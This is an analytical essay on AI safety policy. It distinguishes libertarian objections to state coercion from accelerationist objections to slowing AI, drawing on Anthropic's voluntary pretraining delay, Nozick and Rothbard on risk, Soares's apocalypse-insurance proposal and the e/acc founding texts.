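# How libertarian and accelerationist objections to AI safety policy differ

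## Two objections and a test for telling them apart

AI safety policy is the body of laws, agreements and company rules meant to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Its critics include libertarians, who think individual rights leave the state little room to direct what people do, and accelerationists, who think technology, especially AI, should advance faster. The best-known accelerationists belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began in 2022. The two camps often oppose the same bills, so their objections are easy to confuse. Libertarians typically make the anti-coercion objection, which is to the state forcing AI developers to act or refrain, not to what developers choose freely. The anti-restraint objection, more typical of accelerationists, is that slowing, withholding or limiting AI is itself wrong or ruinous, whoever decides on it.

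A decision at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows where the two objections differ. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data) for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement. No incident had prompted the delay, which was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. Its main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the model's alignment, roughly how well its behaviour fits what its makers intend.

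In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law on the most capable models and proposed five principles for it, the last of which is to pace the frontier. He described Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following that framework voluntarily. If Congress took up the idea and ordered the same six weeks, at the same company and for the same reasons, the model would arrive on the same day, and the only difference would be that Anthropic could no longer decide otherwise.

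Tosin Akintola, who writes for the libertarian magazine Reason, has given grounds for objecting to a government order to delay a model but none for objecting to a developer's choice to delay one. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) presented Amodei's proposals as a grant of power to regulators. In September, Akintola's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) had responded to an earlier Amodei essay and warned of lawmakers whose frameworks would "usurp their ownership and authority". This refers to developers' authority over their own models, which Anthropic uses when it delays one.

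The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took a different line in a 2023 manifesto. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, in a passage that Fortune (2023) quoted, and he went on to call deaths that a missing AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Taken literally, "any deceleration" includes a delay that a company chooses as well as one it is ordered to make. Andreessen wrote this three years before Anthropic's delay, however, so applying it to that case is an inference from his wording and not his reported view.

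### Coercion, voluntary restraint and safety frameworks

Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Laws mostly work by threatening penalties such as fines. A threat proposes to make someone worse off if they don't comply, whereas an offer proposes to make them better off if they do. Telling the two apart requires a baseline for comparison. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still shapes the subject, distinguished two baselines: what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. These can give different answers. If a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some act, that is an offer compared with what would normally happen, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen. The same difficulty arises when a government tells an AI company to change its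 policy or lose a contract. Whether this is a threat depends on whether the company could otherwise have expected to keep the contract, or had a right to.

Some philosophers go further and count only illegitimate threats as coercion. On that usage, "the law coerces developers" would already mean that the law wrongs them, and the anti-coercion objection would be true by definition. A plainer sense, which allows for justified coercion, is better here. A police officer who orders an armed man to drop his gun or be shot is coercing him, and may be right to. Philosophers also dispute whether a threat that fails counts as coercion. Kiener notes that many now think it can, which suits this subject because a critic of state pressure still has a complaint when a company refuses to comply and is punished for it.

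Voluntary restraint is a limit on building, releasing or using AI that a developer adopts without legal compulsion or threat. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, describes two classic forms. A developer can "burn a lead", using some of its head start over rivals for safety work, or it can drop out of the race, slowing down even though others will pass it. The first is limited by the size of the lead, and Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Restraint can still be voluntary when it responds to pressure from competitors. For example, Amodei tells recruits to inform the companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over, in the hope that those companies will copy it. When officials make threats, it can be hard to tell whether restraint is voluntary. Carlsmith remarks that the meaning of "voluntary"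 becomes unclear in agreements between countries once rewards and penalties are involved. The same is true when a company limits itself while a regulator has a rule ready to impose.

A safety framework, also called a scaling policy, is a published document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's scaling policy is one example. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. The developer tests each new model, and if the model has crossed a threshold, the promised safeguards have to be in place before work continues. Carlsmith prefers this structure to a single long pause, partly because it includes a way to satisfy the conditions and move on. The limits are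 voluntary restraint while the company can rewrite the document as it likes, but they become compelled restraint if a statute obliges the company to follow the same text.

### The four cases

Most arguments about AI policy mix the question of whether a limit exists with the question of who decided that it should. Combining the possible answers gives four cases.

| | The developer decides | The state compels |
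|---|---|---|
| Limits kept | Voluntary restraint: wrong on the anti-restraint objection only | Compelled restraint: wrong on both objections |
| Limits absent | Freely chosen speed: wrong on neither objection | Compelled removal of limits: wrong on the anti-coercion objection only |

Someone who holds the anti-coercion objection condemns everything in the right-hand column. Someone who holds the anti-restraint objection condemns everything in the top row. Both therefore reject compelled restraint, and neither objects to a developer that chooses to go fast. Most AI safety bills propose compelled restraint, so a legislative hearing is a very poor place to find out which objection a witness holds.

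The two objections lead to different verdicts in the other two cells. Anthropic's six-week delay is voluntary restraint, so the anti-coercion objection doesn't apply to it, though someone who holds that objection may still approve or disapprove of the delay for other reasons. In compelled removal of limits, the state presses a developer to drop a restriction it has chosen, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. The anti-coercion objection applies here, but a critic concerned only with the restriction has no reason to mind and may well be pleased.

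### Taking away the compulsion

This suggests a test, which is to ask whether an objection to a limit on AI would still apply if the same limit were voluntary. Akintola's complaint about regulators' power would not, because no regulator would be involved, but Andreessen's complaint about deceleration would, because the limit would still slow AI development.

Retellings can easily lose the distinction. 404 Media's headline about Andreessen's manifesto called AI regulation a form of murder, but he had written of "any deceleration". That phrase is harder to read as being about regulators alone, since a company that slows down voluntarily also decelerates AI. The headline has more support in his next sentence, where the murder charge concerns AI that was "prevented from existing". Prevention suggests one party stopping another, so the charge itself could be read as aimed only at regulators.

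The test needs some care because an objection that remains when a limit is voluntary is not always an objection to restraint itself. People object to voluntary limits on at least three grounds: they think the limit is wrong, unwise, or a pretext.

A prudential objection holds that a limit is unwise or useless, without claiming that it wrongs anyone. In September 2026, more than a thousand AI insiders signed a letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini's reply: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" His question applies equally to a fully voluntary slowdown, and he doesn't claim in it that a lab wrongs anyone by pacing itself.

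The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since the anti-restraint objection also covers the claim that restraint is ruinous, and someone might think that losing a race to China would be ruin. The two objections usually differ in whether the complaint depends on what rivals do. Carlsmith gives a toy example of two countries deciding whether to rush towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country gets there first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. With these numbers, there is a strong case for rushing if the rival is rushing, and there can easily be a strong case for holding back if the rival holds back. A critic who reasons like this and expects China to rush will oppose a unilateral slowdown, but will change sides on good evidence that China would slow down too, a condition that Andreessen's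 sentence does not include.

Some critics object to a voluntary limit because they suspect it is a pretext for a law that would favour the companies already ahead. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote of Amodei's call to slow the frontier that the word "functions like a moat", meaning that it protects those companies. This is a suspicion of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it regulates, often by shutting out rivals. Critics who hold it are really objecting to the law in advance. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as first steps towards a framework he wants enacted, which gives the suspicion some support, though someone who sincerely thought the measures were good would probably say the same. To test this complaint, one has to remove the compulsion the critic expects as well as any that already exists. If no law were ever going to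 follow, the critic might still object to the delay as marketing, but that objection would again be about honesty rather than restraint.

A related complaint is hard to reconcile with the view that any deceleration is a form of murder. The Next Web also quotes a former Microsoft executive on the companies asking for brakes: "They could just stop." Akintola's September headline made the same point. This accuses the companies of bad faith, which only makes sense if it is acceptable for them to stop. Someone can dare a company to stop while hoping it won't, so the complaint doesn't amount to an endorsement of stopping.

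One person can hold both objections, and the test as stated will not reveal this. A critic who condemns the voluntary delay objects to restraint, but may or may not also object to compulsion as such. To find out, we can ask what the critic thinks of the opposite corner of the grid, where the state forces a developer to drop its limits. A critic who objects there too holds both views, while one who approves has no separate objection to compulsion, even if they argue in the language of liberty.

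Short of that, another test is whether critics will defend a company whose policies they dislike. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, both frequent critics of AI regulation, did something like this in June 2026 after the takedown of an Anthropic model. According to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), they criticised the government's escalating intervention, "even if you disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy". This is some evidence that they object to compulsion itself, though weaker evidence than a case of compelled removal would give.

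### Rules about means and judgements about outcomes

The two objections also tend to rest on different kinds of reasons. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of libertarianism, distinguishes two ways to care about rights. One is to treat respect for rights as a goal and try to minimise violations, which Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights". A University at Buffalo course module contrasts this with his own view that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of protecting rights.

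The difference matters when violating someone's rights would do some good. Pomona College teaches it with the example of a sheriff who could prevent a greater harm by sacrificing an innocent person. If rights are a goal, the sheriff has to weigh the sacrifice against the harm it would prevent, but if they are a constraint, the innocent person's rights rule it out regardless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives a starker version, in which someone can stop a killer from murdering three people only by killing a fourth, innocent person. On Nozick's view, that is forbidden even though it would result in fewer murders.

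In this form, the anti-coercion objection is a rule about permissible means. Someone might argue that a mandatory six-week delay now is a small imposition that would prevent much heavier state control after a disaster. That argument could persuade someone who wants to minimize coercion, but it should not persuade someone who treats freedom from coercion as a side constraint, because on that view preventing greater coercion later does not justify lesser coercion today.

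The anti-restraint objection, at least as Andreessen put it, is that delay leads to deaths. This is a judgement about outcomes, so it depends on facts, which other people weigh differently. Carlsmith does roughly the same calculation but also counts the lives that delay might save. About 60 million people die each year out of 8 billion, or 0.75 per cent. Suppose, generously, that safe superintelligence would end all those deaths. A year's delay then exposes people now alive to a 0.75 per cent chance of dying, and is worth it to them if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. At the same rate, six weeks' delay across the whole field would have to lower that chance by about 0.09 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks reductions of the necessary size are quite easy to achieve, for some years at least. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose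 2026 analysis Carlsmith discusses, counts only people now alive and finds that his analysis generally supports fairly short slowdowns, a few years at most. Neither disputes that delay can lead to deaths. The real disagreement is over the further claim Andreessen's conclusion needs, that no delay improves safety enough to justify those deaths.

A judgement of this kind can also reverse. If pacing the frontier gets us to advanced AI sooner, or more reliably, someone who wants acceleration should want pacing. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) has the tagline "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Good results could not similarly reconcile a strict side-constraint libertarian to a law that orders pacing.

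The match between objection and form is imperfect. Plenty of libertarians argue from consequences. Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, two economists often cited as influences on Nozick, did not favor natural rights theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A critic who opposes AI laws because he thinks regulators usually make things worse is objecting to coercion on the basis of its outcomes, and better regulators would weaken his objection. The test still sorts him correctly because it depends on what someone objects to, not why.

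If the rule about means is held strictly, however, the two objections contradict each other. Nozick's basic rights are negative: they specify what others may not do to a person, not what others must do for them. A sick person has a right not to be attacked, but no right to have a company train a model that might cure them, unless someone has taken on that obligation. Nozick also describes ownership as the right to decide what is done with a thing, within the limits set by other people's rights, and this includes the right to leave it unbuilt. On this view, Anthropic's delay violates nobody's rights and cannot be a form of murder, while forcing the company to hurry would wrong it. The accelerationist's charge depends on either a positive right to the benefits of AI or a morality of outcomes, and Nozick rejected both as a basis for compelling anyone. He left open whether even side constraints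 might give way to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Libertarians will have to answer that question, because the people who want AI laws mostly say they are trying to prevent a catastrophe.

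## The libertarian argument against compulsion and the problem of imposed risk

Libertarians make two main arguments against laws on AI. The first is that such laws violate the developer's rights, whatever good they do, and the second is that regulation usually does more harm than good. Many writers make both arguments, but the two can lead to different conclusions when a technology might be very dangerous.

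The economist Murray Rothbard, who thought that private firms should supply even police and courts, gave the rights-based argument its most uncompromising form. Nozick disagreed with him and defended a minimal state, but he started from assumptions about rights that Rothbard shared, as Warren (2026) explains in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*. The principles in steps 1 to 5 below come from Rothbard's (1982) *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, and the last two steps apply them to an AI developer.

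1. Each person owns their own body.
2. A person also owns any unowned resource they are first to put to use, and anything its owner sells or gives them.
3. Owners may do as they like with what they own, and make any contract about it, unless they invade someone else's person or property.
4. Nobody may use force against other people or their property except in answer to such an invasion.
5. A law is a command backed by force, so the state may enforce one only against people who invade others.
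6. A company that trains a model on computers it owns or rents, with staff it has hired, invades nobody.
7. The state therefore may not order the company to stop, wait or ask permission.

The libertarian argument depends on what counts as an invasion. Rothbard meant something physical, and he thought the vaguer word "harm" had caused a lot of trouble. If a rival brings out a better razor blade, the old manufacturer's business loses value, but he has no legal complaint because nobody has touched his property. The same reasoning applies to much of what people fear from AI. A worker who loses a job to a model has no legal complaint, and neither does a company that loses its customers to one. The argument has trouble only with physical harms, especially the possibility that a developer's work kills people who never agreed to the risk.

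The libertarian argument also protects a company that limits itself. Ownership includes the right to leave a model untrained, as in the case of Anthropic's delay. The company may also agree with its rivals that they will all go slower, since that is only another contract, and a strict libertarian would have to oppose an antitrust law that forbade it. Nobody is entitled to hurry the company unless it has given up this freedom, for example by promising a customer a model by a certain date. Nozick kept to this position in his later work, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that a society may coercively demand only respect for negative rights.

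### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer's version is about policy, and legislators are more likely to hear it. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), published when he worked at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, Thierer asked whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and deploy something new. He answered that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default", and that anyone who wants to restrict an invention in advance must show why. He contrasted this with the precautionary principle, which in his account would hold back an innovation until its developers prove it harmless. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) applies the same choice of defaults to AI.

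Thierer says that permissionless innovation is about freedom, but most of his reasons concern the harm restrictions do. His main example is the early Internet. Commercial use was prohibited until 1989, and a 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending email for profit over the ARPAnet, the Internet's forerunner, was illegal. The people who made the rule probably meant well and could not picture what they were preventing. This became clear only in the early 1990s, when commercial use took off. Thierer also cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who criticised "trial without error", the requirement that people know how something will turn out before they try it. Wildavsky argued that this stops people from learning and leaves in place hazards that a new technology might have reduced.

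None of this would matter much to Rothbard, who regarded every safety statute as a crime against the people it binds. He would object even to a building code that prevents collapses, because it restricts builders whose buildings have not collapsed. *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) describes a much milder position. According to the paper, most people who use the phrase mean something like "give innovators a bit more breathing room", and they rarely call for abolishing any law or agency. Good evidence that a particular AI law saved many lives at little cost would count against Thierer's position on that law, but not against Rothbard's, because he would still consider the law aggression.

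Both versions accept voluntary restraint, and Thierer recommends it. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), he says that voluntary self-regulation, education, social pressure and the common law are almost always superior to top-down rules. A later post about the book lists "voluntary self-regulation and adoption of best practices" among the constructive ways to deal with worries about new technology. On the gravest AI risks, Thierer writes in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that continuous coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies "will be essential in heading off risks as they develop". A safety framework is a fair example of what he recommends, but he would resist turning it into a statute because he thinks that a sensible industry practice does not automatically make a sensible law.

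His support has a limit. R Street lists as a key point of the same study that bans and pauses are largely futile because many nations will not agree to them. This is a practical objection that would apply to a voluntary pause by American companies as well as a compelled one.

Thierer's default also has an exception, for inventions that someone can show "will bring serious harm to society". Its scope depends on what counts as showing this, and elsewhere in the book he asks for clear evidence of "actual, not merely hypothetical, harm". For most products the two wordings have the same effect, since a few early accidents will supply the evidence. They conflict if the harm is human extinction, which remains hypothetical until it happens, and then nobody is left to consider the evidence or learn from the mistake. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* words the exception in a way that fits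 extinction better, with precaution justified if regulators can show that the consequences would be irreversible, immediate and catastrophic. Extinction is plainly irreversible and catastrophic, but critics of AI laws can still dispute whether the danger is immediate and whether regulators have shown that it exists.

### Is a risk already an aggression?

The rights-based argument has no such exception, so it needs a theory of risk. Suppose a developer's next model has some chance of killing bystanders, who include everyone on Earth. If imposing that risk on them is itself an invasion, step 6 is false, and the state may intervene on libertarian grounds.

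Rothbard denied that imposing a risk on someone is itself aggression. He held that a person may use force in self-defence only once someone else has begun an overt act of aggression. He quoted the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who required that the act be "more than 'risky'" and that the person doing it intend a crime. Rothbard answered the objection that people would then have to live with a lot of danger by saying that life is always risky and that the law can only move risk from one person to another. If the law allowed pre-emptive force, people would be safer from dangerous neighbours but could be attacked by neighbours who merely feared them.

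This is hard to apply to someone who endangers others without meaning to. AI developers do not intend to kill anybody, so by Barnett's test their work is not aggression, however dangerous it is. Yet Rothbard held that a man who fires at an attacker and hits a passer-by must pay compensation, even if his mistake was innocent and his conduct reasonable. Intention therefore matters a great deal in judging an act before it causes harm, but does not affect liability afterwards. This combination is workable as long as compensation can still be collected after the harm.

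Nozick thought the matter much less clear, and he admits in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that actions which risk crossing another person's boundary "pose serious problems for a natural-rights position". A person's boundary is the limit that their rights place on what others may do to them. The problem is deciding how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking the risk is itself a violation. If any chance at all counted, driving would be impermissible. The natural-rights tradition also has no basis for setting a threshold of expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size), because it holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Nozick could not see a principled place for the tradition to draw the line, and he said that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory alternative.

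He then laid out three ways to treat a risky act. A society can prohibit it and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm results. It can permit the act but require the person who does it to compensate anyone harmed. Or it can require that person to compensate everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not.

Paying only the people harmed is the cheapest option to administer, and it is roughly how liability works for most accidents. Nozick saw that death was the hardest case for it, since the victim cannot enjoy the money. As a partial remedy, he suggested that the payment go to the victim's estate, and that people be able to sell the right to it during their lives to a company that bought many such rights. This assumes that the estate, the company and a court will outlast the victim. An accident that killed everyone would leave none of them, so the rights to payment for it would be worthless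 from the start.

Nozick also argued for prohibiting some acts outright because people fear them even when they expect full compensation. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think him lucky. But if a stranger announced that he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month afraid. A system that allowed such acts would frighten many people who were never injured and so never compensated. Nozick added that the fear may fade if the probability of harm is low enough, so whether the argument covers AI depends partly on how likely people think the disaster is.

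Prohibiting a risky activity can harm people who would never have hurt anyone. Someone with epilepsy might drive all his life without an accident, yet taking away his licence to protect others puts him at a serious disadvantage. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, the people made safer must compensate him for that disadvantage. But Nozick did not think we owe anything to a man whom we stop from playing Russian roulette on us. Nor did he think a factory's neighbours must pay its owner for lost profit when they forbid a very efficient but possibly dangerous process. Driving is part of nearly everyone's life, whereas the factory owner can still earn a living in other, less profitable ways.

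An AI company that the state barred from training a more powerful model would be more like the manufacturer than the epileptic, because few people train frontier models and the company could still sell the models it has. So Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher, may allow the state to impose such a restriction, possibly without compensation. Near the end of the chapter, he writes more generally: "We have rejected the view that the prohibition of risky activities is illegitimate." But he does not say how high the risk must be for prohibition to be legitimate.

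Rothbard thought the concession was ruinous. Warren quotes his reply that once people may use force against activities they consider risky, "the sky is the limit". Warren largely agrees, and points out that Nozick would also let a dominant protection agency, the forerunner of his minimal state, forbid ways of enforcing justice just because it lacks information about them. Warren prefers a firm distinction between aggressive actions and those that only raise the probability of harm. An armed robber who tries to enter your house is committing aggression, while known robbers who meet for pizza are at most raising the probability of harm.

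That distinction covers robbers well, but Warren concedes in a footnote that it would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. Training a model with unknown abilities is closer to a dangerous experiment than to a robbery. Warren also discusses a Professor Evil who builds a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button, and thinks it permissible to kill a mad scientist to save the world. But the professor is a villain with a working machine. Libertarians need to settle the case of a well-meaning developer whose chance of causing disaster is disputed, and neither example settles it.

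### Paying in advance

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued from libertarian premises for a very restrictive conclusion in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023). He wrote that in a saner world, AI developers would have to buy insurance against destroying it, at premiums that depended on how recklessly they behaved. He reasoned that a person who takes risks he could never pay for is taking something from the people he endangers, which he called "an indirect form of probabilistic theft" in the comments.

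Ordinary insurance would not help, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim for the end of the world and so should be willing to cover it for very little. Soares therefore wants the premium paid immediately to the people at risk, as the price of endangering them. One commenter correctly objected that a payment in advance isn't insurance. Soares's proposal is closer to Nozick's third way of treating a risky act, which is to compensate everyone exposed to the danger whether or not the harm occurs.

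The bill is the expected loss, which is the total value of the lives at risk multiplied by the chance that the developer kills everyone. If 8 billion people are each valued at $10 million, that total is $80,000 trillion.

| Chance of killing everyone | Expected loss | Payment to each person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $800 trillion | $100,000 |
| 0.38% | $304 trillion | $38,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion | $100 |
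| 1 in a million | $80 billion | $10 |
| 1 in 8 million | $10 billion | $1.25 |

At 1 per cent, the bill is about eight years of world output. No company could pay that, so a rule requiring it to pay or stop would be a ban. At one in a million, a very large company with good access to credit could pay the bill, and many people might be happy to take their $10. Both rows use the same principle and the same value of a life, so a libertarian who accepts Soares's reasoning could end up either demanding a shutdown or letting the developer proceed, depending entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

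A commenter attributed the table's 0.38 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. He valued the world at only 20 times its annual output, which he called a vast underestimate because it left out the value of human life. Multiplying the two and spreading the result over 77 yearly payments gave about $100 billion a year for the AI companies together. With the $10 million valuation, the total is about $4 trillion a year. He was uneasy about the method's implications, since even on his lower valuation anyone with a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year.

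He also worried that a steep enough charge would rule out an action with a 0.38 per cent chance of destroying the world and a 99 per cent chance of creating a perfect utopia. A believer in side constraints could answer that a large prize does not entitle anyone to gamble with other people's lives. But those people might want to take the gamble, and the scheme needs a way to find out whether they do.

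Multiplying by a fixed $10 million is too simple. Another commenter said he would accept a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million, which works out at $6.25 million for a certain death, but would refuse the same risk for any sum if he already had $50 million. If the trade requires everyone's agreement, one such person can block it. Nozick's version requires only full compensation, but he noted that this would in effect forbid any injury that no payment could compensate for.

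A developer could try to compensate people with a share of the future instead of cash. The commenter who used the superforecasters' figure imagined OpenAI planning to keep 10 per cent of the universe and then settling for 9. The 1 per cent it gave up would be worth far more than any premium in the table, but the danger would be the same. Soares replied that he was defending the principle and had no particular scheme to propose.

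Someone still has to set the probability. The developer knows most about its model but saves money by guessing low. A prediction market, which Soares mentions as a possibility, has trouble estimating the risk of extinction because a trader who bets on it cannot collect. Individuals could each name their own price, but then the most frightened or the richest person would have a veto. Rothbard held that risk is subjective and that nobody can add up different people's risks into a total, so he would call the search pointless. If he is right, no premium is correct, including the premium of zero that developers pay if nobody sets one.

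Soares would prefer an arrangement without violence, in which people refused to trade with anyone who would not cover the risks they imposed. He doubts that the world can organise this, so as a last resort he supports a global shutdown enforced by states. He accepts much of the libertarian premise and still wants restraint to be compelled, which is an unusual combination.

### Replies to the problem of risk

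One commenter on Soares's post objected that it treats developers as wrongdoers because someone thinks they will cause harm, when they have not caused any. This is probably the most natural libertarian reply. Another commenter warned that anyone who wants to take away a libertarian's freedom need only "make up an externality to suit" (an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction). His examples included banning hamburgers to avert climate collapse and banning gay sex to avert divine punishment. To guard against such claims, Rothbard demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt in civil as well as criminal cases, and held that a court that was unsure should do nothing.

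This is more sensibly read as a demand for proof of the danger than for proof that the harm has occurred. If the harm had to have occurred, no court could ever act against a risk of extinction, and the reply would protect a developer with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone as fully as one with no chance at all, which seems too much to accept. A court can be certain that a revolver has one bullet in six chambers without knowing whether the next pull of the trigger will fire it. Another commenter imagined discovering, from a delivery of strychnine and a neighbour's diary, that the neighbour planned to poison you, and thought you would be justified in stopping him before he touched your food. AI developers lack the poisoner's motive, but the example shows that evidence can be good enough before anyone is hurt. Nobody can calculate the risk from AI as exactly as the risk from the revolver,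 so the objection that the harm is speculative is strong against a claim that rests on one person's estimate, and gets weaker as tests and accidents provide better evidence.

Libertarians who distrust prediction often prefer liability, which lets a company build what it likes and makes it pay for any damage it causes. Thierer recommends enforcing existing legal norms, especially through the common law. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has also appealed to product liability. For most harms this is a serious alternative to licensing. If a model gives a customer ruinous advice, the customer can sue, the court can look at what happened, and nobody has to estimate the probability of harm beforehand.

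Rothbard's own rules would make such suits very hard to win. The plaintiff must prove a strict causal chain beyond reasonable doubt, and an employer is not liable for what an employee does. He holds drivers, not car manufacturers, responsible for exhaust fumes, which suggests that the victim of a crime committed with an AI model could sue the criminal but not the developer. According to Econlib, hurdles like these leave his absolute right to be free from pollution without practical force. A libertarian who offers liability as the remedy for AI risk needs rules more favorable to plaintiffs than Rothbard's.

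Even a generous version of liability is limited by what a company can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion caused the deaths of a million people, at $10 million each, it would owe $10 trillion and could pay at most a tenth of it. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore not make it careful enough. A company would expect lower legal bills from causing human extinction than from injuring one customer, because extinction would leave no one to sue. Rothbard allowed only victims, or their heirs and assigns, to do so.

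Libertarians could fix this by making developers pay beforehand, as Soares suggests, or by having courts add damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Either way, someone would have to estimate the probability of the worst case, so liability would lose its main attraction, which is that nobody has to make that estimate.

Distrust of the state is a stronger reply than the others. A libertarian commenter who sympathized with the aim of Soares's scheme complained that it would give lawmakers a lot of discretion, which they could easily abuse to punish activities that ought to thrive. He thought some version might work if people could broadly agree on how to calculate expected harm, but that such a method was a long way off. The possibility of extinction does not make officials wiser or more honest, and it may make the problem worse, because they can use it to justify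 almost anything.

But if the state doesn't act on an estimate of the risk, the developer will, and it will be judging its own case with other people's lives at stake. Nozick's principle of compensation could help restrain officials, since people who had to compensate those they restricted would ask for fewer restrictions. However, he waived compensation for very dangerous and unusual processes, which is how supporters of AI laws describe frontier training. Courts that hear evidence from both sides, or narrow rules that lapse unless legislators renew them, might also limit abuse. Someone who rejects every such safeguard has to claim that official error is the greater danger at any probability of extinction, even 50 per cent.

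Voluntary restraint avoids much of this dispute, so libertarians have their own reason to welcome it. A developer that believes its next model has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone can hold it back without persuading an official, a court or an insurer that the figure is right. But its rival may put the chance at one in a million and carry on, and under Rothbard's rules other people could only refuse to deal with the rival or try to change its mind.

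## The accelerationist argument in its two founding texts

Accelerationists often write as if someone were obliged to build AI, an obligation that the libertarian case doesn't include. Their reasons appear in two short texts. Two people using the names Beff Jezos and Bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which they describe as a quickly assembled list of points. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, who founded and runs the company Extropic. The list sets out the reasoning step by step, though it isn't quite the movement's first document, since it refers readers to an earlier post by someone called Swarthy. The other text is Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which puts Beff Jezos and Bayeslord at the top of its list of "patron saints".

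### From thermodynamics to markets

Verdon and Bayeslord begin with a theory of how life emerged. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that when energy flows through matter, the matter can rearrange itself into forms that are good at absorbing the energy and shedding it as heat. This is dissipative adaptation. Verdon and Bayeslord derive it from results by the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, which relate the chance that a process runs forwards to the chance that it runs in reverse. In a simple form:

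P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy (roughly, disorder) that the process produces, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces 1 unit is about 2.7 times more likely to run forwards than backwards, and one that produces 10 units is about 22,000 times more likely. Verdon and Bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing free energy (energy available to do work) and turning it into entropy.

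They then climb from physics to the economy:

1. Things that replicate use more free energy, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
2. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale, because it lets an organism spot patterns that help it get resources.
3. Many intelligent agents together, such as a company or a state, form a "meta-organism".
4. Under capitalism, meta-organisms compete, and resources typically go to those that are useful to civilization.
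5. Capitalism is therefore itself a form of intelligence, which keeps rearranging civilization so that it captures energy and grows.
6. People should help this process to accelerate and should not try to slow it.

They credit the fifth step to the British philosopher Nick Land in a footnote, where they call his work the founding text of accelerationism. Andreessen also takes his term for technology and markets combined, "the techno-capital machine", from Land.

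Only the sixth step is about what people should do. The others are descriptions, and even these are less secure than the equation. The equation compares a process with its own reversal, whereas Verdon and Bayeslord need to compare one future with another, which would also require knowing how easily matter can reach each of them. The physics could be entirely right without settling anything about AI policy, so how they use it matters more. They use it to support two separate arguments, one against central control and one about the direction the universe is going.

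### Variety and central control

Verdon and Bayeslord think competition among many different approaches finds useful things better than top-down planning does. They support this with the fundamental theorem of natural selection, by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. In their wording, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.

Suppose, for example, that half of an industry's output comes from companies that grow by 10 per cent a year and half from companies that grow by 30 per cent. The average growth rate is 20 per cent. The faster companies produce a larger share of the output each year, so the average rises, at first by a little under one percentage point a year, which is close to the variance in growth rates of 0.01. If every company grew by 20 per cent, the average would not change, because selection would have no differences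 to act on.

Accelerationists give several reasons why a central authority would do worse than decentralised decision-making. Its models of society are too simple, it sees only part of what is happening, and society is too chaotic for anyone to steer accurately. Even total surveillance wouldn't help if officials had to put what they saw into terms a human can understand. Information also degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top damages every level below. Authorities tend to make society more uniform so that they can control it, which removes the variety that adaptation depends on. Andreessen draws on Hayek's work on knowledge to argue much the same, saying that the people closest to the buyer have the information and the centre "knows nothing".

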